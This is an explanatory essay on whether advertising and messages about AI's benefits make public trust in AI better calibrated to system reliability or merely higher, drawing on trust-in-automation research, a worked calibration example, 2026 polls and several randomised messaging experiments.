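# Does Showing People AI's Benefits Make Their Trust More Accurate or Only Greater?

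## What it means for trust to follow reliability

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the expectation, among a mostly non-expert public, that AI systems and the organisations behind them will perform as hoped when someone depends on them. Companies, governments and pollsters often say that this trust would grow if more people saw what AI does well. Researchers who study how people work with machines, by contrast, want trust to be accurate, which means high for systems that usually get things right and low for systems that often do not. Showing people AI's benefits might make trust both greater and more accurate, or it might raise trust in good and bad systems alike. No one could tell from an opinion poll which had happened.

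By 2026 the question had become a practical one in the United States, because many Americans had grown more negative about AI. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In one of them, by the Pew Research Center, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Some polls were less negative, such as Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), which found 46% of views favourable and 45% unfavourable. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The AI industry responded to this negative opinion partly by advertising.

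On 23 July 2026, Meta released a one-minute film with the message that "the future is for everyone". It ran the film on its own platforms and paid to place it elsewhere (Hall, 2026, *Meta bets on people in a wildly optimistic AI promo*). A company spokesperson called it the first advertisement in a wider effort to answer catastrophic accounts of AI (24matins, 2026, *L'IA de Meta fait rêver dans les slogans, moins dans les preuves*). The narrator says "we're betting on people, and we like those odds" over footage of concerts, snowboarding and laughing children (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Call us whatever the hell you want'*). AI hardly appears. The name of Meta's latest model, Muse Spark, flashes up on a laptop and the Meta AI interface follows a little later, but neither is explained. One advertising executive told AdNews that Meta was selling an emotional relationship with the future rather than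 a particular product (AdNews, 2026, *Meta's 'The future is for everyone'*).

Advertisements for data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, made more concrete claims. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Google and Meta, set up groups such as Oregon Connects and Virginia Connects. Baumhardt (2026), in *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*, found near-identical advertisements from these groups in seven states. The Oregon advertisement credits data centres with clean-energy investment, good jobs and a smarter power grid, and says they are "committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't". Oregon Connects would not say who funds it. North Carolina Connects spent nearly $370,000 on television in one month. Curi (2026), in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground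 states*, reported that a separate group, Build American AI, announced on 31 August that it had about $50 million and would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Moore (2026) in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*. Moore also quotes an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group, who disputes the claim about costs and says that data centres mostly do not pay for the new power plants they require. MPR News (2026) reported that election advertisements from both parties blamed data centres for rising energy bills.

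Neither campaign shows viewers how often an AI system gets its work right. Someone who trusted AI more after watching Meta's film would not know whether Muse Spark, a bank's fraud detector or an airline's chatbot deserved the extra trust. The film might lead that person to try a product, and they could then learn from experience how reliable it is. But the film alone is close to a pure benefit message, meaning a communication that presents what AI does well, or the good it will bring, and leaves out or plays down its failures.

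### Trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary for judging such messages comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A user who can check every answer without effort, or who doesn't care whether the answer is right, doesn't need trust. Lee and See find an element of expectation in the definitions they collect, and the simplest way to quantify trust is to measure how strongly a person expects a system, or the people who run it, to perform as hoped when the person depends on it.

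Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, and people may do that with or without trusting the system. Lee and See distinguish the two using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action. Trust is the attitude and reliance the action, and other factors can intervene between them. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a clerk whose employer requires a piece of software relies on it all day, whatever the clerk thinks of it. A rise in the number of people who use AI is therefore weak evidence about trust.

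Reliability is how often a particular system does a particular task correctly under stated conditions. A program that transcribes 95% of words correctly in a quiet room may do much worse in a noisy street, and its accuracy at transcription is weak evidence of how well it summarizes. Trustworthiness is broader, because whether a system or an institution deserves trust depends on honesty and good intent as well as reliability. Lee and See quote the sociologist Bernard Barber, who separated two expectations that people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech. One is that someone will do a job competently, and the other is that they will put another's interests ahead of their own. A surgeon, for example, may meet only one of these expectations.

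Lee and See open with examples that show why telling everyone to trust automation more, or to trust it less, is poor advice. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost benefits the machines could have brought. More trust would have helped at the mills but not on the ship, where the crew already trusted a broken instrument.

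Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They show it on a graph of trust against capability. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, and the region above it represents over-trust. Lee and See call the region below it "distrust", but "under-trust" is clearer because distrusting a bad system is not a mistake. Following earlier work by Bonnie Muir, Kraus and colleagues (2019) state in *The more you know* that a user's trust should ideally correspond exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

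Resolution, which some papers call discrimination, is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones. It is poor when a large difference in capability between two systems makes only a small difference to how much a person trusts them. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is right on average but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a person's average trust may match the average quality of the systems even if the person can't tell which ones are better.

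Lee and See add a third property, specificity, which is the degree to which trust is tied to particular parts of a system and particular times. Someone who lets a chatbot draft a letter but checks every court case it cites has trust that is specific to functions. If their trust also falls after an update makes the chatbot worse, it is specific in time as well. In the fullest sense, calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is at each function and changes when that reliability changes.

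### One system, "AI", and the people in charge

All of this assumes there is a specific thing whose reliability someone could measure. People who say they trust or distrust AI may mean one system, such as the program that reads scans at the local hospital, but often they mean AI as a category, or the companies that build it and the governments that buy or regulate it.

The Gallup survey covers all of these. Gallup asked about AI as a category (whether it does more harm than good), about institutions (whether businesses will use AI responsibly), and about whether AI is better or worse than people at certain jobs, such as driving a car and giving medical advice. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who rated AI worse than people at driving fell by seven points, while the share who said AI does more harm than good only went from 40% to 39%. People can come to think better of a technology's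 skill without thinking better of its effects. Other polls don't cover the technology itself. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, from November 2026, was about the heads of major AI companies. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most American voters do not trust those leaders to decide in society's interest.

Testers can measure an error rate only for a specific system, for example by giving it a thousand scans with known diagnoses and counting the mistakes. Even the Gallup question about driving is too broad for this, because it specifies a task but not a system, and a driverless taxi is very different from a lane-keeping aid in a family car. To measure an error rate for AI as a whole, someone would first have to decide which systems to include and how much weight to give each, and the result would depend on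 those choices. Companies and governments have track records that provide real evidence about them, but there is no agreed way to count failures of "responsible use."

People can reasonably base their initial trust in an unfamiliar AI system on how similar systems usually perform. But they go wrong when they rely on their opinion of AI in general instead of information about the particular system. Researchers call it spillover when information about one system changes a person's attitude towards another. A general message about AI's benefits depends on spillover, since its sponsors hope that the warm feelings it creates, with a few examples or none, will extend to everything called AI.

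### Four systems and two ways to inform people

A small calculation shows how trust can improve by one measure and stay the same by another. Trust and reliability are both scored from 0 to 1, so trust of 0.50 means that a person expects a system to be right half the time. Four systems, A to D, have reliability ranging from 0.95 down to 0.40, and a person who knows nothing about them trusts each at 0.50. The average gap is the mean distance between trust and reliability across the four systems. A simple measure of resolution is the person's mean trust in the better pair, A and B, minus their mean trust in the worse pair, C and D.

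| | Reliability | Trust at the start | Trust after a benefit message | Trust after information on each system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| System B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| System C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| System D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Average gap | | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| A and B minus C and D | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At the start, the gaps between trust and reliability are 0.45, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10, which average 0.25. The person badly under-trusts the two best systems, slightly under-trusts C and slightly over-trusts D. A message about the benefits of AI in general then raises the person's trust in every system to 0.65. The gaps become 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.25, and their average falls to 0.20, so by that measure the message worked. But resolution is still zero, because the person still can't tell the best system from the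 worst, and over-trust in D has grown from 0.10 to 0.25.

Information about each system moves trust to 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, and the average gap drops to 0.075. The person now trusts the better pair 0.25 more than the worse pair, so there is some resolution, although the true difference in reliability is 0.40. Trust in D has not changed. Average trust is slightly higher than it was after the benefit message, at 0.675 against 0.65, and almost all of the rise has gone to systems reliable enough to justify it.

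A stronger message about AI's benefits would not close the gap between trust and reliability. If people trust all four systems equally, any trust level between 0.60 and 0.85 gives an average gap of 0.20, and any level outside that range gives a larger one. A campaign that raised trust from 0.65 to 0.85 would leave the average gap unchanged and increase over-trust in system D from 0.25 to 0.45. Messages that raise fear have the same limit. Lowering trust in every system from 0.50 to 0.35 would eliminate over-trust in D, but it would also raise the average gap to 0.35 and leave resolution at zero.

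Whether the benefit message helps on average also depends on which systems a person meets, which the message doesn't describe. If the four systems are replaced with weaker ones, with reliabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30, the same rise in trust from 0.50 to 0.65 increases the average gap between trust and reliability from 0.125 to 0.225. Someone could defend a general benefit message by arguing that most of the systems people meet are better than people think. That may well be true in some markets and some years, but the argument needs evidence about how reliable those systems are.

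The gain in the original example shows up in results as well as in attitudes. Suppose a person working alone gets 60% of each task right, and hands a task to a system only if their trust in it is above 0.60. At first they hand over nothing and score 0.60. After the benefit message, they hand over every task and average accuracy rises to 0.70. The message therefore helps overall, but it also leads them to give system D a task they would do better themselves, and accuracy on that task falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Once they have information on each system, they use A and B, keep the other two tasks, and score 0.75.

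Whether the benefit message helps overall depends on how serious each mistake is. Over one round of the four tasks, the message prevents an average of 0.60 mistakes with A and B combined and adds 0.20 with D. If a mistake on D's task is more than three times as harmful as a mistake on the others, the person would be better off without the message. More trust can therefore be an improvement on average without being calibrated, and the average does not show where the harm occurs.

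### Why poll figures do not fit this sum

Survey results cannot go straight into the table, because a poll share is the percentage of people who say they trust AI, while a trust level is how much one person expects of one system. If 55% of people say they trust AI and AI systems are right 80% of the time, the 25-point difference is meaningless as a measure of how much the public under-trusts AI.

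The same 55% is compatible with very different levels of trust. If 55 people in a hundred trust a system at 0.60 and the other 45 at 0.40, mean trust is 0.51. If the 55 trust it at 0.95 and the 45 at 0.45, the mean is about 0.73. If everyone above 0.50 tells the pollster that they trust the system, the published share and the mean also need not move together over time. The share rises by ten points and the mean by 0.002 if ten of the hundred people go from 0.49 to 0.51, while the mean rises and the share stays the same if ninety go from 0.55 to 0.90.

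Answer options add to the difficulty. Gallup (2025) reported that 31% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, 3% "a lot" and 28% "some", while 41% did not trust them much and 28% did not trust them at all. Turning these answers into a level of trust requires giving each one a number. If the four answers are scored at 1, two-thirds, one-third and 0, the mean is 0.35. If they are scored at 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, it is 0.21. Nothing in the survey favours one scoring over the other. The share with a positive view also depends partly on which answers are offered, because many people choose a neutral answer when there is one, as 37% did in the Pew survey that Roser cites.

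Polls are good evidence of how the public feels about AI and which groups feel it most strongly, but they cannot show whether people trust a machine too much or too little. The usual questions do not specify a system or a task, so even if the scale were perfect, there would be no reliability to compare the answers with.

### What a study has to measure

To answer this question, a study needs several systems, or several kinds of answer from one system, whose reliability differs by known amounts. It also needs to measure each person's trust in each system or kind of answer before and after they see a message about AI's benefits, and to include a control group that doesn't see the message.

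The table shows why researchers need to test several systems. If they tested the benefit message only on system A, the gap would shrink from 0.45 to 0.30 and they would report that the message had made trust more accurate, but if they tested it only on system D, the gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.25 and they would report that it had misled people. They need to include both systems to see that the message raised trust by the same amount in each.

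Unless an AI system's reliability is known, a study can show that people's trust in it increased but not whether that trust became more accurate. Studies of public messages usually have this limitation because they measure how people feel about AI, or about some use of it, without an error rate to compare with the answers. Studies that do fix a system's accuracy tend to be laboratory experiments in which people work through a task with a machine's help, and they rarely test anything like an advertisement.

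Measuring trust before people see a message shows where they began. This matters because a rise in trust is a correction for someone who trusts a system too little but an error for someone who already trusts it too much. Researchers with large, randomly assigned groups can estimate a message's average effect by measuring trust only afterward, but they cannot tell which people it helped.

The control group is needed because public opinion can change for reasons unrelated to the study. In the Navigator Research polls, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026, and a month later the figures were 46% and 45%. A company that had launched a campaign between the two polls could have claimed credit for the ten-point rise in net favourability. With a control group, researchers can subtract the effect that the news had on everyone.

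It helps to ask people for a number in the same unit as reliability, such as how many of the system's next 100 answers they expect to be right. People are not very good at this, and some say 50 when they mean that they have no idea. This problem affects resolution less than the average gap, because resolution depends on differences between one person's answers. A person who rates every system too low can still rank them correctly. The most informative figure is the change in resolution among people who saw the message minus the change among people who did not. In the four-system example, with an untreated control group, that figure is zero for the benefit message and 0.25 for the information about each system. Recording whom or what people follow when they have to decide can also show whether a change in trust affected their behaviour.

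### Reasons for trust other than accuracy

Passing this test would show that trust follows reliability, but not whether people ought to trust a system, because trust should also depend on intent, fairness and who benefits.

Fairness comes closest to being measurable as reliability. A program that screens job applications might be right 98% of the time for a majority group, which makes up 90% of applicants, and 68% of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy would be 95%, but someone from the smaller group who trusted it at that level would be badly over-trusting it. Reporting reliability for each group would correct this, though the applicant still would not know whether the employer had known about the difference and bought the program anyway.

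An AI system can be very accurate without being intended to serve the person using it. A shopping assistant may accurately predict what a customer will buy and use the prediction to steer the customer towards whatever earns the seller most. A customer who learns that the assistant has a very low error rate on the task its owner set has a reason to be more careful, and a researcher who scored that caution as under-trust would be measuring the wrong thing. In terms of Barber's distinction, the assistant is competent, but nobody has promised to put the customer's interests first.

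The dispute over data centres is almost entirely about who gains and who pays. In Hillsboro, Oregon, the 11 largest data centres owned by technology companies will receive property-tax breaks averaging $294,000 per full-time employee in the current tax year, according to reporting that Baumhardt cites. A resident can think chatbots are excellent and still object to those tax breaks. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a survey in which 61% of American adults oppose new data centres near their homes, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate they believe AI to be. The promise that data centres pay their own costs can be checked against tax records and electricity contracts.

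Researchers therefore have to ask about competence and motives separately to learn how a message affected trust. If people learn that a system is right 95% of the time and still distrust the company that sells it, they may have understood the figure correctly.

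## Studies that showed the public AI's benefits

On 15 and 16 September 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult showed 1,522 American adults 65 real examples of AI doing something useful, and the share who trusted the technology rose from 41% to 55%. The poll's margin of error was 3 percentage points, so the 14-point rise is too large to be an accident of who took part. If nobody stopped trusting AI, roughly a quarter of the people who had not trusted it changed their answer. Scribner (2026) suggested in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* that AI uses which save lives or stop fraud might change doubters' minds.

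The five examples that did best came from different fields, and Scribner gives each a "trust bump" of between 54% and 56%. A Department of Veterans Affairs tool flagged more than 130,000 veterans at risk and helped connect them to care. A fraud detector caught suspicious transactions before any money left the account. A Mayo Clinic program spotted pancreatic cancer on CT scans up to three years before diagnosis. GraphCast is a tool for early warnings of hurricanes, floods and extreme heat. A Johns Hopkins system cut deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by about 20%.

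That label is misleading. The 56% is most likely the share of people who said they trusted AI "a lot" or "somewhat" more after reading about the veterans' tool. Scribner writes that the pollster wanted to see what made people trust AI "a lot" or "somewhat" more. Trust started at 41%, so a rise of 56 points would have taken it to 97%. A rise of 56 percent would have taken it to 64%, well above the level it reached after all the examples together.

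The figures for single examples may be weak evidence that anyone's mind changed. A person who already trusted AI and a person who went from strong distrust to mild distrust could both say that an example made them trust it somewhat more, but neither would add to the 14-point rise. Even for the most persuasive of the 65 examples, 44% of people did not report trusting AI more.

### What the poll cannot show

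Scribner mentions no control group, and the questionnaire itself could have shifted opinion. Anyone who reads 65 favourable stories and answers questions about whether they inspire trust can guess what the pollster is looking for. People who have repeatedly said that an example made them trust AI more would also look inconsistent if they then gave the same overall rating as before. A control group that answered the trust question twice, with unrelated reading in between, would show how much of the rise came from repeating the question, but it would not remove the hint in the examples. To do that, the pollster could ask about trust a few weeks later in a seemingly unrelated survey, which would also show whether the effect had lasted. Scribner reports no such follow-up.

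All 65 examples were successes, and at least the leading ones describe achievements rather than error rates. The number of veterans the tool flagged does not reveal how many of them were at no special risk, or how many at-risk veterans it missed. Suppose that 100 people in 100,000 have an early pancreatic cancer and that a program finds 60 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the healthy people, it raises 999 false alarms to find those 60 cancers. If it wrongly flags 0.01%, it raises about ten. A story about cancers found years early would be true of both programs, though a hospital might reasonably buy one and reject the other. (Whether the 65 systems are typical of their fields is a separate matter, on which the records of deployed systems have more to offer.)

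The trust question covered all of AI, so its answers don't show whether someone came to trust only the Johns Hopkins system or also a chatbot's legal advice. The leading examples also concern competence, while much distrust of AI concerns other things, such as ethics. Scribner cites an Economist/YouGov poll from late July in which 72% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, and a program's skill at reading scans has little bearing on that.

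Morning Consult's own tracking data fit poorly with the idea that noticing AI's benefits leads people to trust it. Laughlin writes in *The AI Trust Report* that Americans were turning against AI even as they found more reasons to use it and recognised its practical benefits, and that AI had become one of the least trusted industries the firm tracks. In most countries outside the English-speaking world, trust was stable or rising. The tracking data are consistent with the September poll because, outside a survey, people hear about AI's benefits along with everything else about it. But to get a 14-point rise from an advertising campaign, a company would have to hold people's attention through dozens of positive stories and keep them from seeing negative ones.

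### A message about buildings and its effect on chatbots

Randomised experiments avoid several of these problems because they assign people at random to a message or a control group. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports one with 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The control group, about 430 people, read nothing. The rest read one of four paragraphs, two favourable to AI and two unfavourable. In each pair, one paragraph cited a scientist or scientific study and the other cited a news article.

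People who read a favourable paragraph learned that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. They also learned that AI, combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon electricity, could reduce energy use by 40% and carbon emissions by up to 90%. A hurried reader might credit AI alone with these larger reductions. The unfavourable paragraphs were about the electricity AI consumes and included an estimate that using AI in every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. Neither kind of paragraph covered how often AI systems make mistakes.

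Brodeur and colleagues then asked whether AI would affect the environment negatively or positively, on a scale from -100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable paragraphs raised this by 20.5 points and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 29.4. The favourable paragraphs had almost the same effect whether they came from a scientific study (20.4 points) or a news article (20.7).

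When the researchers asked what impact AI had according to the text, people who had read a favourable paragraph gave an average answer above 70, but their own belief averaged only about 29. They understood the message as strongly positive, but their beliefs moved at most a third of the way towards it. So they did not just repeat what they had read, though some may have leaned towards the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Although they became more optimistic, they felt less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing, by about 4 points on a scale that averaged 49.

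These results cannot show whether the favourable message made anyone's beliefs more accurate, because there is no agreed value for AI's net effect on the environment to compare them with. But from the same starting point, people's beliefs moved in opposite directions depending on whether the researchers had selected favourable or unfavourable facts, and at most one of those directions can lead towards the truth.

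The most important result for calibration was a side effect on interest in chatbots. Brodeur and colleagues asked people without a paid chatbot subscription how likely they were to buy one in the next six months, again on a scale from -100 to 100. Those who had read about AI's energy savings in buildings scored 8.0 points higher than those who had read nothing, though they were still unlikely to buy (about -39 instead of -47). Software that manages heating and cooling has almost nothing in common with a chatbot apart from the label "AI", so Brodeur and colleagues conclude that consumers put such different products into a single category.

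The pattern was similar for household appliances. The favourable paragraphs moved people's preferences towards an AI-enabled thermostat by 11.2 points, which is reasonable, since a thermostat helps control a building's energy use. But they also moved preferences towards an AI-enabled fridge by 12.3 points and an AI-enabled washing machine by 9.5. The shift for security cameras was 6.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. On average, people still preferred the traditional version of every product. The estimates are too imprecise to rank, but there is no sign that the effect was weaker for products less related to the message.

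The effect on the chatbot subscription question is probably real, but someone should repeat the experiment before building much on it. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the message did nothing, was 0.021. That is below the usual threshold for significance of 0.05, but the question was one of eight secondary outcomes, and anyone who tests eight outcomes has a fair chance of finding something by luck. With a standard correction for eight tests, the threshold would be about 0.006, which this result does not meet. However, the effect was similar in the two groups that read good news (8.6 and 7.4 points), and it was slightly larger when the researchers did not adjust for people's characteristics.

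If the effect is real, it resembles that of the benefit message in the four-system example, which raised trust in every system by the same amount. The paragraph on buildings gives readers no information for telling a good chatbot from a bad one, so any goodwill it creates extends equally to accurate and inaccurate chatbots, and resolution does not improve.

Buying a subscription, however, is different from trusting a chatbot's answers. Someone who had worried that AI was bad for the climate might have felt freer to pay for it after reading the message, without expecting it to be right more often. Two other results fit this explanation. The favourable paragraphs did not increase how much people planned to use chatbots, which is odd if readers had come to think chatbots more dependable. And the unfavourable paragraphs, which mentioned ChatGPT by name, lowered planned use by 9.3 points although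 they contained nothing about its accuracy.

Readers of the favourable paragraphs did not become significantly more positive about AI's effect on their own lives, their work or humanity. For humanity, the change was 1.8 points on the 200-point scale. The unfavourable paragraphs lowered expectations for humanity by 10.5 points. They may also have lowered expectations for people's own lives and work, but these two effects disappeared when the researchers left out their statistical adjustments. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the favourable text was about buildings and the unfavourable text was about AI in general, so the wider effect may reflect the wider subject rather than a greater influence of bad news.

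### Regulation and subsidies

Companies that advertise AI's benefits usually have an interest in how governments treat them, so it matters whether benefit messages change people's views on policy as well as their feelings. Brodeur and colleagues state in their abstract that positive messages reduced support for regulation, but the result in the body of the paper is weaker. The two favourable paragraphs together reduced support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 4.2 points on the 200-point scale (p = 0.069).

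That misses the usual threshold even on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Brodeur and colleagues could use this test because they had predicted a fall before they collected their data. A two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.138. The uncertainty around the estimate ranges from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about one. The news version reduced support by 6.0 points and passed the one-sided test, while the version that cited a scientific study reduced it by 2.5 points and did not. Because the two texts were otherwise almost identical, the gap between their effects is more likely to be due to chance than to any greater influence of journalists. A small fall in support for regulation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish one. Support was high to begin with, at about 42 on the scale from -100 to 100, and remained well above zero after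 people read the favourable paragraphs.

The message had a much clearer effect on support for public spending. Support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating, ventilation and cooling rose by 15.4 points, from about 7 to about 22, and the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The message had praised this same technology, so this is not spillover. Someone who believes that a product will cut emissions has a sensible reason to support subsidizing it. Whether that reason is good enough depends on whether the product delivers the savings, and the message offered only a projection for 2050.

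Like the Morning Consult poll, the experiment took place in one sitting, and Brodeur and colleagues leave how long the effects last to later research. The sample may also have been more comfortable with AI than most Americans. Members of the control group used chatbots more than once or twice a week on average, and 18% paid for one.

### AI news and other science news

There is evidence that people distinguish between uses of AI when the uses are described one by one, although spillover suggests that they treat AI as one thing. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran an experiment in March and April 2024 with 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel. Everyone read three short news excerpts, one each about language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half read about AI: the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a program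 that detects cervical cancer in images, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The other half read about how babies learn language through rhythm, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each excerpt, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the advance, based on what they had read.

Nikolova and Angrisani found that respondents trusted the AI advances less than the alternatives in all three fields. The gap was 1.22 standard deviations for relationships, 0.75 for language and 0.23 for medicine (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). In medicine, men trusted the cancer-detection program almost as much as the experimental treatment, with a gap of 0.03, while the gap for women was about 0.35.

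These gaps do not show whether news about AI raises or lowers trust, because Nikolova and Angrisani had no group that read no news and rated its trust in the same uses of AI. Suppose people who read no news would rate a cancer-detection program at 3.0 out of 5, people who read about it rate it at 3.4, and people who read about the ovarian cancer treatment rate that treatment at 3.6. The AI news would have raised trust in the program by 0.4, but the experiment would still show 0.2 less trust in the program than in the treatment. The gap would be the same if the news had lowered trust in the program from 3.8 to 3.4.

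The size of each gap also depends on what Nikolova and Angrisani chose to compare. Replika is a product that people can use and be hurt by, whereas the role of brain chemicals in love is a research finding, and trusting a finding means little more than believing it. GPT-4 and the study of babies differ in the same way. Medicine was the only area where both groups read about something a patient might one day depend on, and it had the smallest gap. Part of the apparent distrust of AI in dating and language may therefore be the ordinary caution people feel about products but not about facts.

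Nikolova and Angrisani also tried to explain the gaps in trust. After each excerpt, they asked people how afraid and how excited they felt, whether they thought the advance could benefit humanity, and how well they understood it. To estimate how much of the gap each response explained, they multiplied the difference in that response between people who read about AI and the other readers by how closely the response was related to trust.

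| Part of the trust gap, in standard deviations | Language | Medicine | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Excitement | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Perceived benefit to humanity | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Understanding | 0.05 | less than 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Not explained by these four | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Whole gap | 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.22 |

Fear mattered most for language, excitement for medicine, and perceived benefit for relationships. In medicine, the four responses together accounted for about 90% of the gap, mainly because people found the AI program less exciting and less beneficial than the experimental drug. How well they thought they understood the program made almost no difference.

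An advertiser might conclude that the way to raise trust in medical AI is to make people excited about it. The analysis does not justify that. Nikolova and Angrisani assigned the excerpts at random, but nobody assigned the feelings. People reported excitement and trust one after the other, about the same excerpt and on the same scale, so trust could have produced the excitement, or a general liking for the story could have produced both. If excitement does raise trust, that would be a reason for caution, since a story about an unreliable program can be just as exciting as a story about a reliable one. (The next section but one considers why good news about a technology also makes it seem less risky.)

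The experiment does show that people react differently to different uses of AI. The same participants read about the companion chatbots and the cancer program, and their distrust of AI relative to other science was about five times as large for the chatbots. Trust that varies with the task is closer to what Lee and See call specificity than to a blanket opinion of AI. Nikolova and Angrisani did not compare anyone's trust with the three systems' error rates, so that trust may not be calibrated, and it is hard to know what an error rate would mean for a digital companion. Together with the results on chatbot subscriptions, the difference between the chatbots and the cancer program suggests that people use specific information when they have it and otherwise rely on the general label, which is all that a message about AI in general gives them.

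### Shorter messages and messages about risk

In March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some also read a sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read one saying that it brings dangers and could end humanity, and others read both sentences or neither. Participants then gave their views on developing AI, funding it with public money and banning it, and the researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 to 4.

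People who had read the optimistic sentence scored 2.59 on average, compared with 2.50 for those who had read neither sentence and 2.41 for those who had read the pessimistic one. Only the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic groups was statistically significant, and it was small. With groups of about 500, the true effect of the optimistic sentence, compared with reading neither, could have been anything from slightly negative to about 0.2. The often-quoted finding that optimistic framing produces more support for AI than alarming framing is therefore correct, but it does not mean that optimistic framing produces more support than no framing.

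Pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they seemed to matter in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the optimistic sentence next to images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the pessimistic sentence next to villainous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. None of these pictures shows how well any system works, so the difference of about half a point suggests that public support may not simply follow performance.

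*Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured people's views of AI's benefits, but its experiment tested only the effect of reading about risks. In their study of 984 internet users in China, the researchers randomly assigned participants to read either no scenario or one about harm to social welfare, to their own jobs, data and finances, or to ethical norms. All three scenarios lowered acceptance of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and the threat to people's own interests lowered it most. The paper also reported that perceived usefulness and ease of use promote acceptance, but its evidence for this is a correlation. Participants rated how useful and easy to use they found AI tools before the scenarios were presented, and those who gave higher ratings were also more accepting. This could be because people who already like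 AI rate it as more useful. The study is good evidence that reading about AI's harms reduces acceptance, but it cannot show whether reading about its benefits increases it.

The randomised experiments found much smaller changes in general attitudes than the Morning Consult poll did. One optimistic sentence may have raised support for AI by 0.09 on a five-point scale, and a paragraph about energy savings had no detectable effect on what people expected AI to do for humanity. The amount of information may explain part of the difference. Bingaman and colleagues suspected that their sentences were too brief and too general, and they cite nanotechnology research which suggests that specific benefits to individuals persuade people more than broad ones. Morning Consult gave people 65 specific examples. Its poll also had no control group, which may explain the rest of the difference. An experiment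 in which half the participants read the same 65 examples and the other half read 65 unrelated stories would show how much each explanation contributes.

None of the studies below asked people about systems with known error rates.

| Study | Sample | Message | Control group | Outcome | Reliability measured? | How long effects were followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, in Scribner | 1,522 US adults, September 2026 | 65 positive examples of AI | None reported | Trust in AI as a whole | No | No follow-up reported |
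| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 US adults, 2025 | One paragraph on AI's energy savings in buildings or on its energy use | Read nothing | Beliefs about AI and the environment, policy views, buying intentions | No | One sitting |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | 1,491 US adults, March–April 2024 | Three excerpts on AI advances | Read three excerpts on other science | Trust in each advance | No | One sitting |
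| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 US adults, March 2020 | One sentence on AI's benefits, its dangers or both, with or without pictures | Read only a definition of AI | Support for developing, funding and not banning AI | No | One sitting |
| Ma and colleagues | 984 internet users in China, published 2026 | One of three scenarios about AI's risks | Read no scenario | Acceptance of AI tools | No | One sitting |

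## Surveys of whether people who know or use more also trust more

A pollster who shows people 65 examples of useful AI is testing the old idea that people resist a technology because they know too little about it, and that information will bring support. Critics call this the deficit model. Surveys can test it without showing anyone a message. If the model is right, people who already know more about a technology should like and trust it more than people who know less.

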